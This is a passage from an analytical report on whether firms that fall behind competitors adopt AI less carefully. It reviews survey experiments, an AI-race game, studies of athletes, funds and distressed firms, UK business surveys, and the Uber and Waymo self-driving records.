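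The estimated response to foreign rivals was slightly negative and could be due to chance. Portuguese firms apparently feel little need to follow when they learn that German firms are investing heavily.

The 0.57 links a share of rival firms to a share of one firm's budget, so it doesn't mean that ten new AI investors would bring in another 5.7. The Italian slope for robots is closer to describing a chain reaction of that kind. If a subsidy persuaded ten firms in a hundred to buy robots, a slope of 0.7 would imply that seven more follow, then about five more, and so on until about 33 have adopted. But that assumes every firm notices what its rivals do, and the managers in these experiments mostly hadn't.

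Both slopes also depend most on the managers whose beliefs were least accurate and who were most willing to change them. A manager who already follows competitors closely would learn little from such a message.

### Fear of rivals, or news that AI works

A manager who learns that rivals are investing in AI may worry about losing customers to them, and may also conclude that AI must be worth buying because so many similar firms have bought it. Only the worry is competitive pressure, since the conclusion that AI is worth buying would affect even a monopolist.

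Baumann and colleagues set out a model that includes both. Leaving out foreign firms, it reduces to:

planned investment = (1 − λ) × R + λ × K

Suppose a firm invests (1 − λ)R + λK, where R is what it believes AI is worth, K is how much it expects its rivals to invest, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the value of its own investment depends on theirs. If news raises K by 10, a firm with a λ of 0.58 that learns nothing about AI's value invests 5.8 more. A firm with a λ of 0.3 that also raises R by 4 increases its investment by the same amount (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10), although it reacts much less to competition.

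The model also assumes that λ is never negative, which rules out lagging firms becoming discouraged and cutting back when their rivals pull ahead. Real firms may still do this, and a positive average response could include some that did.

Comparing markets is one way to separate the two motives. If firms respond out of fear, they should respond more where many firms compete than where a few dominate. Both main studies made this comparison using a standard index of how concentrated sales are. The table shows the estimated slopes, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

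| Study | Less concentrated markets | More concentrated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, plans for robots | 0.57 (−0.04 to 1.17) | 0.73 (0.21 to 1.26) |
| Euro area, AI's share of investment | 0.80 (0.02 to 1.58) | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.76) |

The Italian firms responded slightly more in concentrated markets, and the euro-area firms responded more in competitive ones. Neither difference is reliable, because the ranges overlap almost completely. Baumann and colleagues treat the euro-area difference as suggestive evidence of competition, but it looks weaker when changes in expectations and changes in plans are examined separately. For every 10 points of underestimation, firms raised their planned AI share by 1.4 points in both kinds of market. The estimated response is larger in competitive markets because managers there changed their expectations less, so the same rise in plans is divided by a smaller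 change in expectations.

The measures of concentration are also crude. The Italian study divides the whole economy into 11 sectors, one of which is "trade". A hardware shop competes with other shops nearby, and a national figure for trade can't show how many there are.

An experiment in Germany offers some evidence for learning. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), the trial's registration, describes three groups of firms surveyed in June 2024. One received research on the productivity gains from generative AI, another received the rate of AI adoption in its own industry, and the third was for comparison. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that the information made firms more optimistic about AI's potential to raise productivity. Informed firms were also more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

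In Germany, news about competitors also made firms that hadn't yet adopted AI more optimistic about their own business, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of being left behind. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, which looks like a reaction to competition. Those cuts could also hide a gain in productivity, since most firm-level studies measure output by revenue.

Good news about AI doesn't always increase adoption. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025) recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain through an online panel in November 2025. Each watched a video of about two minutes on AI's productivity benefits, its potential to replace workers, or basic facts about AI companies. The productivity video had no significant average effect on managers' plans. Most managers already thought well of AI, and about three-quarters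 had teams that used it at least weekly. But the video made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

The video about replacing workers had a much larger effect. Managers who watched it planned to hire less and scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower on measures of their plans to adopt AI and their willingness to argue for it. About two-thirds of them scored below the average of the comparison group. Merritt and colleagues didn't tell anyone about rivals, but news of a competitor's AI project often comes with news of its job cuts. Such news might lead a chief executive to adopt AI faster but make a department head more reluctant.

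In IBM's 2025 survey of chief executives, 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology, which suggests that many executives who feel the pressure still don't approve of haste. These answers are weaker evidence than the experiments because they concern technology in general, executives may not know what drives their own decisions, and IBM sells AI and advice on using it.

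### Firms already behind

The two main studies compare firms by size, not productivity, so they don't show whether lagging firms react more strongly than frontier firms. In Italy, the slope was 0.93 for firms with a smaller market share and 0.36 for those with a larger one. In the euro area, it was 0.84 for firms with lower sales and 0.43 for those with higher sales. Smaller firms appear to react more strongly in both comparisons, but both differences could be due to chance, and small firms aren't necessarily less productive.

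The one comparison by AI use is in an appendix to the European Central Bank's version of Baumann and colleagues' paper, which separates the 2,311 firms that already used AI from the 1,005 that did not. Users raised AI's planned share of investment by about 1.8 points for every 10 points by which they had underestimated domestic rivals. Non-users raised it by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

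If news of rivals' progress made the firms furthest behind in AI use rush to catch up, one would expect the opposite. Non-users who weren't given the news planned to put 4.1% of their investment into AI, compared with 10.2% among users, so the news would have widened that gap. But this is weak evidence of how non-users respond to pressure, because the domestic figure barely changed their expectations about domestic rivals. They may not have believed the figure, or may have thought it didn't apply to them. The two-stage estimate for non-users is too imprecise to use.

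Firms that already use AI respond more strongly than non-users. This fits competition a little better than learning as the motive, because users know something about whether AI works and should have less to learn from their rivals' decisions. However, expanding an existing project is easier than starting one, and users may have learned that heavier use was worthwhile.

### Plans, actions and care

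Apart from Menkhoff's follow-up, these results show only what managers said they would do. A manager may intend to buy robots and then fail to get a loan. Some respondents may give the answer they think a central bank wants. Cullen and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because a wish to please would presumably have raised reported plans for AI as well as robots. According to *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the registration of the Italian trial, the researchers intend to ask some of the same firms a year later whether they adopted AI.

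The information was also unusual because it came from an official survey, not from vendors or the press, and didn't include how much rivals had gained.

None of the experiments measured caution. Researchers asked firms whether they would adopt AI or how much they would spend on it, but not what checks they would apply. Baumann and colleagues came closest. They asked firms with little or no AI use what held them back, and the possible answers included concerns about privacy or ethics and distrust of AI's output. Firms that chose those answers might be careful or just uninterested in AI.

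A larger AI budget doesn't show whether a firm has become less careful. A firm that moves another €18,000 of its investment into AI could spend it on testing its existing system or on a second, untested one.

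## Whether people and firms take more risk when behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Unlike the experiments on news about rivals, theirs made players choose directly between speed and safety. The title overstates their results. Studies of athletes, fund managers and troubled companies help to show how much of its claim is likely to be true.

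### A race between two players

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player's company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The race ran for at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split it. Each round also paid a small sum, which was 1.4 units higher for an unsafe choice than for a safe one, whatever the rival did.

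At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had registered two predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose safe development more often with a cap of 90% than with a cap of 60%, and they expected players' taste for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, and players chose unsafe development 56% of the time under both caps. The researchers added the 10% group later,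 and its players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.)

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers did after seeing the data. They estimated how a player's lead affected that player's next choice, depending on what both players had done in the previous round. The table shows their coefficients as changes in the odds of choosing unsafe development when a player is one step ahead instead of level. The last column also accounts for the player's choice in the first round.

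| Previous round | Change in odds | Change in odds, allowing for first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose safe | −21% | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −4% | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +23% | +19% |
| Both chose unsafe | +28% | +23% |

Only the top row clearly fits the title. Its estimate has a p-value of 0.113 in the first version and 0.048 in the second, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. After choosing unsafe development, players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. In a simpler model with one effect of position for all rounds, being ahead is also associated with slightly more unsafe choices, but this could be due to chance.

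This simpler model may mislead because unsafe choices put players ahead. People who are always reckless therefore tend to lead, so comparing different people makes leaders look careless, even if the same person becomes more reckless after falling behind. Accounting for the first-round choice removes part of this problem, which may be why the effect in the top row gets stronger. Comparing each player's choices only with their own choices in other rounds would work better.

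The rival's previous choice predicted behaviour more strongly than the player's position. In the simpler model, an unsafe choice by the rival more than doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next, raising a 50% chance to about 70%. Being one step behind raises a 50% chance to about 57%, even in the case that best fits the title.

Players may respond to a rival's unsafe choice partly because they fear falling behind, since a rival who chooses unsafe development gains half a step on a player who chose safe. If that were the main reason, the rival's choice should matter most to players who had just been safe. But a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the estimated odds of the player choosing unsafe next by 1.8 when the player had been safe, and by 2.7 when the player had also been unsafe and so had lost no ground. The difference could be due to chance, but the pattern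 looks more like copying or retaliation than catching up.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled a population in which people copy successful strategies. The model has four strategies. Two never change their choice, and the other two copy the rival's last choice, one starting with a safe choice and the other with an unsafe one. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but none of its strategies depends on who is ahead, so it supports the finding about copying more than the one about falling behind.

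The rules also encouraged losing players to make unsafe choices. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units in every round at no risk. A player who was certain to win could lose more than 100 units in a setback. With a cap of 60% and nine rounds, one more unsafe choice would gain that player 1.4 units but add about 7 units to the expected loss. Real companies that fall behind are not exempt from setbacks. The title is therefore best read as a hypothesis that this experiment makes somewhat more plausible. The two researchers caution that their estimates are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next.

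### Athletes just behind the leaders

Weightlifting has larger stakes, and it gives a cleaner measure of risk because lifters must announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier bar is harder to lift but counts for more. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They could compare the same athlete at different ranks within one competition, which removes the effect of talent and of that year's training.

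Lifters took the most risk when in sixth place. They announced at least 1.8 kg more than when in first place, about half of the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect faded further down the ranking, and lifters in eleventh to fifteenth place announced about the same weight as the leader. Simpler estimates of the effect at sixth place are smaller, at 0.7 to 0.9 kg, but the pattern across ranks is the same.

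Prizes explain much of this pattern. Announced weights rose most sharply between first and second place and between third and fourth place, where a small improvement can bring a gold medal or a place on the podium. Compared with lifters who had close rivals on both sides, those close behind the rival above and far ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg more, while those far behind the rival above and just ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg less. Lifters also took more risk when more than half of their competitors were within 10 kg of them.

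Adding 1.8 kg is a mild gamble, because each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by only about 1.2 percentage points. The main objection to applying the result to firms is that a lifter loses little by failing. Only the best successful lift of each type counts, so an athlete who has already lifted 150 kg keeps that result after failing at 155. But a firm that releases an untested AI system can end up worse off than before.

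Lifters closer to the top were also less likely to succeed with a given weight. They were at least 10% more likely to lift the weight they announced when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Genakos and Pagliero think that pressure harms the leaders' performance. If something similar happens in companies, a leader could have more accidents than a firm further back without choosing to take more risk, so accident records alone would be a poor measure of a firm's caution.

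Athletes also respond to rivals below them. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) studies amateur bench press competitions, which offer no prize money. Lifters attempted heavier weights under pressure from either a higher-ranked or a lower-ranked rival. Pressure from below slightly raised their chance of success, while trying to overtake someone above lowered it. This fits the models of close races, in which both sides take risks.

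*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* tested whether trailing teams take more risk in the final stage, as predicted. Data on professional sports teams did not support this prediction.

### Fund managers at midyear

Mutual funds are closer to ordinary business because their managers compete for customers. Investors move money into the funds with the best results in a calendar year and are slower to leave the worst. Suppose a fund at the top gains 20% in new money, one in the middle gains 2%, and one at the bottom loses 3%. A manager who expects to finish in the middle would gain 2%, but an even chance of finishing at the top or the bottom would bring in 8.5% on average. A manager who is already behind in June also has the laggard's usual reason to take risks.

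*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds losing at midyear increased the volatility of their returns more than winning funds did. For years this was the standard evidence that people take more risk when they are behind, but two later criticisms show that such a pattern can easily arise without anyone deliberately taking more risk.

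Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, too few to estimate volatility well. Monthly returns also bias the estimate, because one day's return is correlated with the next day's.

The other criticism is that sorting funds into winners and losers by their midyear returns also partly sorts them by risk. A fund's risk fluctuates for many reasons. If the market rises in the first half of the year, funds that happen to be taking more risk than usual are more likely to be winners. In the second half, their risk drifts back down to normal while the losers' risk drifts up. A researcher could mistake this for managers reacting to being ahead or behind, even if none of them did. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, showed that this "sorting bias"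 explains why earlier studies disagreed. After correcting for it, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind at midyear raised their risk in the second half.

Trailing funds can become riskier relative to leading funds either because they take more risk or because the leaders take less. Suppose both groups start with a volatility of 15%. The trailing funds become 1.2 times as volatile as the leaders if they go up to 18%, or if the leaders go down to 12.5%. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, argue that the leaders take less risk. In their model, every fund starts with the maximum risk because only the top place brings a large reward. In the final period, only the leader changes its risk, reducing it to protect its position if its lead is big enough. Their data on funds with similar investment styles support this prediction. By the same logic,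 a survey that found more careful use of AI at leading firms wouldn't show that lagging firms had become careless, since the leaders might have more to protect.

There is some evidence that leaders take more risk too. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, a 2024 working paper, reports that hedge funds at the bottom of the ranking at midyear later had return volatility 0.2% higher, on average, than those at the top. But when the researchers divided funds into fifths by performance, they found a U shape, with volatility rising among both the best and the worst performers. A model by Basak and Makarov predicts that, when funds can't sell borrowed shares to bet on falling prices, those ahead at midyear will choose more volatile portfolios than those behind.

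The main objection to all these studies is that a manager can choose a volatile portfolio carefully. A manager who moves from electricity companies to biotechnology shares has taken more risk, but may have researched every share thoroughly.

### Companies close to bankruptcy

Finance researchers have spent decades looking for companies that gamble because their lenders would bear most of the loss. Such a firm need not be less productive than its rivals, since a productive firm can also borrow too much. But the research is relevant here because the least productive firms are more likely to run short of money, and because it is one of the few areas where economists have observed risk-taking by firms instead of individuals.

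The best-known positive result comes from Eisdorfer's *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (2008). Companies normally invest less when the future is more uncertain, since they can wait. The owners of a distressed company may want the opposite, because greater uncertainty raises the chance of recovery. In 40 years of data, Eisdorfer found that when volatility was high, distressed firms invested more and their investments produced less value. This evidence is indirect because it shows when distressed firms invested, but not whether they chose riskier projects.

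The oil and gas industry allows a more direct test, because accounting rules make companies report exploratory drilling separately from drilling in proven fields. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2015) uses these figures from the annual reports of 184 US companies for 1997 to 2010. Exploratory drilling was riskier, as about 26% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of wells in proven fields. On average, companies put 32% of their capital spending into exploratory drilling.

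Companies with more debt put a smaller share of their spending into risky projects. When a firm's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, that share was about a fifth lower, which would take the average from 32% to roughly 25%. Firms also cut this share in the years before they declared bankruptcy.

Since a cautious firm may find it easier to borrow, Gilje also compared companies that had similar debts before the sudden falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, but whose reserves lost different amounts of value. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% for the harder-hit companies and from 4% to 18% for the others. The harder-hit companies cut risky drilling relative to the others. The price falls might simply have made exploration less attractive for those companies, but in other years, falls in the value of reserves did not change the mix of drilling.

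A study of hurricanes helps to explain why the two results differ. Hurricanes damage firms unpredictably, and only about half of the firms seriously exposed to them insure against them. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018) compares firms before and after a hurricane strike, according to how close to failure they were beforehand. It measures each firm's risk by how much share prices fluctuate in the industries in which the firm operates.

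| Firms | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| Healthy, no hurricane | +0.2 points |
| Moderately distressed, hit by a hurricane | +1.2 points |
| Highly distressed, hit by a hurricane | −0.3 points |

The fall in risk among highly distressed firms could be due to chance. The rise among moderately distressed firms is larger than at least nine-tenths of the changes in the whole sample. These firms raised their risk mainly by closing their safer businesses, which seems to have made them more likely to fail. Among firms that hurricanes hit, the moderately distressed were six percentage points more likely to fail in the next ten years than the highly distressed. Among firms that hurricanes missed, they were ten points less likely to fail.

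Aretz and colleagues attribute the difference to lenders. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain level, and a firm that breaks one gives its bank a say in how it operates. Few moderately distressed firms had broken their covenants, while many highly distressed ones had. After a hurricane, moderately distressed firms took more risk if they had kept their covenants and less if they had broken them. The oil companies in Gilje's study that faced the strictest covenants also cut their risk the most. In earlier work, the same three economists had traced Eisdorfer's result to distressed firms that lenders had not yet identified as distressed. Eisdorfer's and Gilje's findings can therefore both be right, about companies at different stages of decline.

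The hurricane study's measure of risk is its weakest part. A company that closes its food business and keeps its software business becomes riskier by this measure, however carefully it runs the software business. The study's explanation also applies only partly to AI. A bank that watches a borrower's debts might stop it from betting heavily on a new AI system, but would probably not notice that the borrower's staff had stopped checking the output of its existing one.

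### Missed targets and uneven cash flow

Firms can also be behind their own targets without being close to bankruptcy. Small Japanese shipbuilders became more cautious when this happened, as described earlier. But Audia and Greve measured risk by shipyard expansion, which is expensive. A small shipbuilder with poor results may want to gamble on a bigger yard but be unable to pay for it, and the data can't distinguish this from caution. AI subscriptions cost far less, so lack of money is less likely to stop a small firm that wants to try a chatbot.

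Bacchiocchi and co-authors (2026) found that Italian firms with volatile cash flow were more likely to patent AI. Firms under pressure may be more willing to bet on the technology, but a firm with volatile cash flow can still have excellent average performance. Developing AI could also cause the volatility, because it costs money for years before it earns any. Other IT spending is also associated with more volatile earnings. Because the result is about patents, it applies more to firms that build AI than to firms that buy it.

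### A steady rise or a peak

Most of these studies couldn't have detected a peak in risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a straight-line effect of each step of lead, so their results can't show whether players who were hopelessly behind behaved differently from those who were only slightly behind. Their races were also short. After nine rounds, a player who always chose unsafe development would lead one who always chose safe development by only 4.5 steps, and the gap would be smaller in most races. The comparisons of winning and losing funds have a similar problem because they group funds just below the middle with those at the very bottom.

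The weightlifting and hurricane studies directly compared moderate and large distances, and both found that risk-taking was highest at a moderate distance. This matches the worked example of the careful and hasty rollouts, where the firm gambled only at a moderate gap. The studies of distressed oil companies and small shipbuilders are also evidence against risk-taking rising steadily with distance, since the firms in most trouble took less risk. The better guess is that it peaks at a moderate distance. A lifter in fifteenth place plays safe because a medal is out of reach, while a company close to failure may do so because its bank insists. The hedge fund results are the main exception, since funds at both ends of the ranking took more risk.

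Research on how careful firms are with AI could easily miss a peak in risk-taking among firms that are moderately behind. Suppose 20% of leading firms skip testing, compared with 50% of firms moderately behind and 20% of firms far behind. A survey that combined the two lagging groups in equal numbers would find that 35% of lagging firms skip testing. Readers might conclude that the firms furthest behind need the most attention, even though those firms are as careful as the leaders.

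## How careful leading and trailing firms have been with AI

Surveys about AI safeguards usually group firms by size or by how much AI they use, not by productivity. They therefore can't show whether carelessness peaks among firms that are moderately behind, but they do show which firms say they check their systems. Outsiders have examined particular companies closely enough to compare leaders with laggards in two industries, self-driving cars and AI model development.

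### What executives say about AI risk

In autumn 2025, North Carolina State University and the accountancy bodies AICPA and CIMA surveyed 1,735 executives around the world. Beasley, Branson and Pagach (2026), in *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, separated out the 453 who said generative AI was "mostly" or "extensively" affecting their organisation's business model. These organisations use AI heavily by their own account, but they aren't necessarily productive.

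The full sample includes the 453, so comparing them with it understates the difference. The last column of the table removes them by calculation.

| Share of executives who said | Most AI-changed (453) | Everyone (1,735) | Everyone else (1,282) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a top risk | 69% | 46% | 38% |
| AI is not an important risk | 8% | 24% | 30% |
| Leaders or the board focus on AI risk | 65% | 30% | 18% |
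| We are prepared for AI regulation | 51% | 27% | 19% |
| Rivals may be using AI better than we do | 54% | 30% | 22% |

In the Journal of Accountancy's *AI early adopters pull ahead but face rising risk, global report finds*, Tom Hood, an executive at the association that unites AICPA and CIMA, concludes that early adopters take AI risks more seriously. The association has an interest in that conclusion because it offers AI training and guidance, but the table supports what Hood says.

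Firms that use little AI may be neglecting its risks, or they may have fewer risks to manage. A builders' merchant whose staff use a chatbot to polish emails has much less reason to put AI on the board's agenda than a lender that uses it to decide loans.

Some of the less AI-changed organisations seem to have neglected AI risk. Among their executives, 38% ranked AI as a top risk, but only 18% said that their leaders focused on it. At least half of the executives who saw a serious risk therefore worked for organisations whose leaders paid it little attention. Among the 453, the two shares were almost equal. Having less to guard can't easily explain the gap, because these executives themselves considered the risk serious.

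However, the question didn't specify what kind of risk. A translation agency might rank AI as a top risk because it could lose customers to AI, and testing its own software more thoroughly wouldn't prevent that. Some of the 453 may also tend to choose high numbers on a scale, which would raise their answers about leaders' focus and preparedness as well as the business model.

Across regions and industries, there is no simple link between using AI and worrying about it. In North America, 19% of executives said AI was having a large effect on their business model, and 27% put it among their ten biggest risks, the highest share of any region. In Central and South Asia, the figures were 36% and 21%. Mining had the largest share of executives reporting a large effect (45%) and the largest share saying AI was not an important risk (37%), although only 35 mining executives took part.

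In the last row of the table, the organisations that AI had changed most were more than twice as likely as the others to worry that competitors were using it better. In the euro area experiments, firms already using AI also responded more to news about their rivals. These findings are a reason not to assume that fear of rivals is found mainly in firms that have fallen behind in AI use.

None of this measures caution directly, since a board can discuss AI risk at every meeting while staff release untested systems. In addition, about a fifth of respondents worked for charities, universities or government bodies, which face less competition than firms do.

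### Who checks the output

A fairer comparison covers only firms that use AI and looks at what they do with its output. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025. Of the 700 that used AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none (DSIT, *AI Adoption Research*, 2026).

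The share of businesses reporting at least some checking was 87% among those with five to nine employees, 77% among mid-sized ones and 87% among large ones. The dip in the middle may partly be due to chance, since the 700 users were spread over four size groups. Very small firms may also check more because the owner already reads everything that leaves the office, and large firms because they can assign somebody to do it.

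Interviews with 100 of the businesses showed that whoever had used the AI was usually responsible for reviewing the result, and only a few firms had a set procedure, such as a checklist. Firms that checked nothing tended to use AI rarely or to have started recently. A small construction firm, for example, used its AI assistants about once a month and didn't monitor them. Some firms thought that ChatGPT's output needed no checking, including a large company that used it to save time.

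The evidence here supports both explanations of the American survey. A firm that uses a chatbot to tidy one letter a month risks very little by not reading the result. But a firm that has just started using AI has had less chance to see the mistakes AI makes, so some of the unchecked use is probably due to inexperience.

The interviews also show why some firms hurried. Many users said they had adopted AI mainly to stay competitive. They believed most businesses already used it, but only 16% did. Italian and euro-area managers instead underestimated how many of their rivals used AI. In the survey itself, however, only 12% of firms interested in AI gave competition as a reason, while 65% named efficiency. Most firms with concerns about trust said these had not prevented or delayed their use of AI.

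Security controls are less common than human checks. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025. It found that 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were considering it. Of the businesses in these three groups, 24% had security practices for managing AI risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

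The 24% includes firms that had not started using AI, but it still limits how many AI users could have had AI-specific security practices. About 7% of all businesses had them, since 24% of 31% is about 7%. Even if all of those businesses had adopted AI, they would be only about a third of the 21% that had. At least six in ten adopters therefore had no AI-specific security practices, or didn't know of any.

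Ordinary security controls increase steeply with firm size, as the table shows, and they are a rough guide to which firms can add controls for AI.

| Security measure | Businesses with fewest employees | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal cyber security policy | 31% | 89% |
| Two-factor authentication | 43% | 90% |
| Staff training in the past year | 14% | 84% |
| Review of immediate suppliers' security | 12% | 48% |

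Reviewing suppliers matters most for firms that buy AI, since much of what could go wrong is inside the vendor's product. But firms sometimes buy a product despite knowing about a weakness. A manager at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business told interviewers that the firm had adopted a new customer database without two-factor authentication, even though the manager had pointed out the problem during the installation.

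Small and large firms thus look equally careful when researchers ask about human review, but very different when they ask about security. Neither result shows which firms lag in productivity, because small firms can be highly productive, as Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) points out. A small firm without a security policy may be efficient and never have needed an IT department.

Vendors claim to measure the effect of competition more directly in their surveys. TrendAI, a division of the security company Trend Micro, commissioned a study of 3,700 decision-makers in 23 countries. Shadow AI Watch reports that 67% had felt pressure to approve AI projects despite security concerns. About one in seven called their concerns extreme but approved the project anyway, to keep up with competitors or meet demand inside the company. TrendAI sells AI security, so it gains from alarming results. The figures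 also combine pressure from rivals with pressure from colleagues and don't separate leading from lagging firms.

### Unsteady productivity among French firms

Careless installation of AI might also show up as unusually large swings in a firm's productivity. In *Predictive AI and productivity growth dynamics*, Fontanelli, Guerini and colleagues (2025) looked for such swings in 7,915 French firms with at least ten employees, of which 1,200 used predictive AI in 2018. They calculated each firm's annual productivity growth from 2014 to 2019 and measured how widely it varied.

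Growth varied about 10% more among AI users than among other firms of similar size, age, productivity, industry and region. When the economists matched users more closely with non-users, the difference fell to about 6%. For a firm whose annual growth typically varied by 20 percentage points around its average, a 6% increase would raise that to about 21 points.

To test whether AI users had always been less steady, the researchers repeated the first comparison for 2007 to 2012, before modern AI was in common use. The estimated difference was about 8%, close to the 10% for the later period, and only its wide margin of error made it statistically insignificant. The researchers took the lack of significance as reassurance, but firms that went on to use AI may already have been less steady. In the version published by the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, Fontanelli and colleagues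 rightly call the result an association.

Fontanelli and colleagues report that volatility was higher among firms that bought AI but not among those that built it. In the table, the estimated increase compares each group with matched non-users, and the range is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard errors. The two middle columns show simple averages.

| Group | Firms | Employees | Productivity index | Estimated increase in volatility |
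|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 6,603 | 46 | 195 | – |
| Buyers | 686 | 82 | 238 | 6% (−1% to 13%) |
| Builders | 230 | 259 | 294 | 7% (−5% to 19%) |
| Firms that do both | 266 | 221 | 381 | 8% (−5% to 22%) |

The estimates for all three groups are nearly the same. The estimate for buyers is a little more certain because there are three times as many buyers as builders, but even it only just meets a lenient statistical standard. The data don't show that building AI protects a firm from instability.

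The finding about technical staff is somewhat firmer. Among buyers, the increase in volatility was smaller where computing engineers and technicians worked a larger share of the hours. It disappeared at a share of about 18%, but the average buyer's share was under 3%. Technical staff may test a purchased system before colleagues rely on it, and recognise when its output is wrong. Firms with more technical staff may also manage technology better in general. The researchers measured staffing in 2014, so the firms didn't hire these people in response to later problems with AI.

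Firms that bought AI were on average 22% more productive than non-users and had almost twice as many employees. They were less productive than firms that built it, whose lead over other firms persists after accounting for selection, but an industry's least productive firms are more likely to be among those using no AI. So even if buying AI did make firms' productivity less steady, the result would apply to fairly productive firms that lacked technical staff, rather than to laggards. Unsteady productivity also doesn't prove carelessness, and neither do the volatile earnings of firms that invest heavily in IT.

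### Uber and Waymo

Firms' caution is easier to observe with self-driving cars, because a serious crash can bring in official investigators. On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Uber had run its testing programme.

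The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was looking at a phone.

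Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number to one, although the system still depended on people. Managers could review recordings of operators at work but rarely did. The programme had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber had therefore fallen short in at least two of the practices that define caution, testing and human review.

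Uber was also well behind. Days after the crash, *The New York Times* reported from internal documents that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California in 2017. The companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but that can hardly explain a difference of several hundredfold. Waymo had also begun running cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel by the end of 2017.

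Some evidence suggests that Uber's managers thought in terms of catching up. In text messages disclosed in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, the engineer who then led the programme told the chief executive that they were in a race in which second place meant losing, and talked about taking every available shortcut. But the engineer sent those messages before the cut in operators and had left by the time of the crash, and the shortcuts may not have involved safety.

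Waymo's later record is much better, but it still includes safety problems. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

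In this industry the laggard, Uber, was less careful than the leader, Waymo. Arizona's light regulation, which the investigators also criticised, can't explain the difference, because Waymo tested in the same state. But Uber may have been less careful for reasons other than falling behind. Waymo had been working on the problem since 2009 and Uber only since 2015, so Uber had had less time to learn how operators lose concentration. Uber's management might also have been careless even if the company had been ahead. Causation may also have run the other way, if Waymo's patient testing helped put it ahead.

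The evidence about the two companies is uneven too. Investigators examined Uber's internal practices because somebody died, and nobody published an equally detailed account of Waymo's practices in 2018. Other trailing companies that tested carefully attracted no such attention. Waymo's crash rate also doesn't show how careful it was on its own, because a company with better technology would have fewer crashes than a rival that took the same precautions.

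### Safety grades for AI developers

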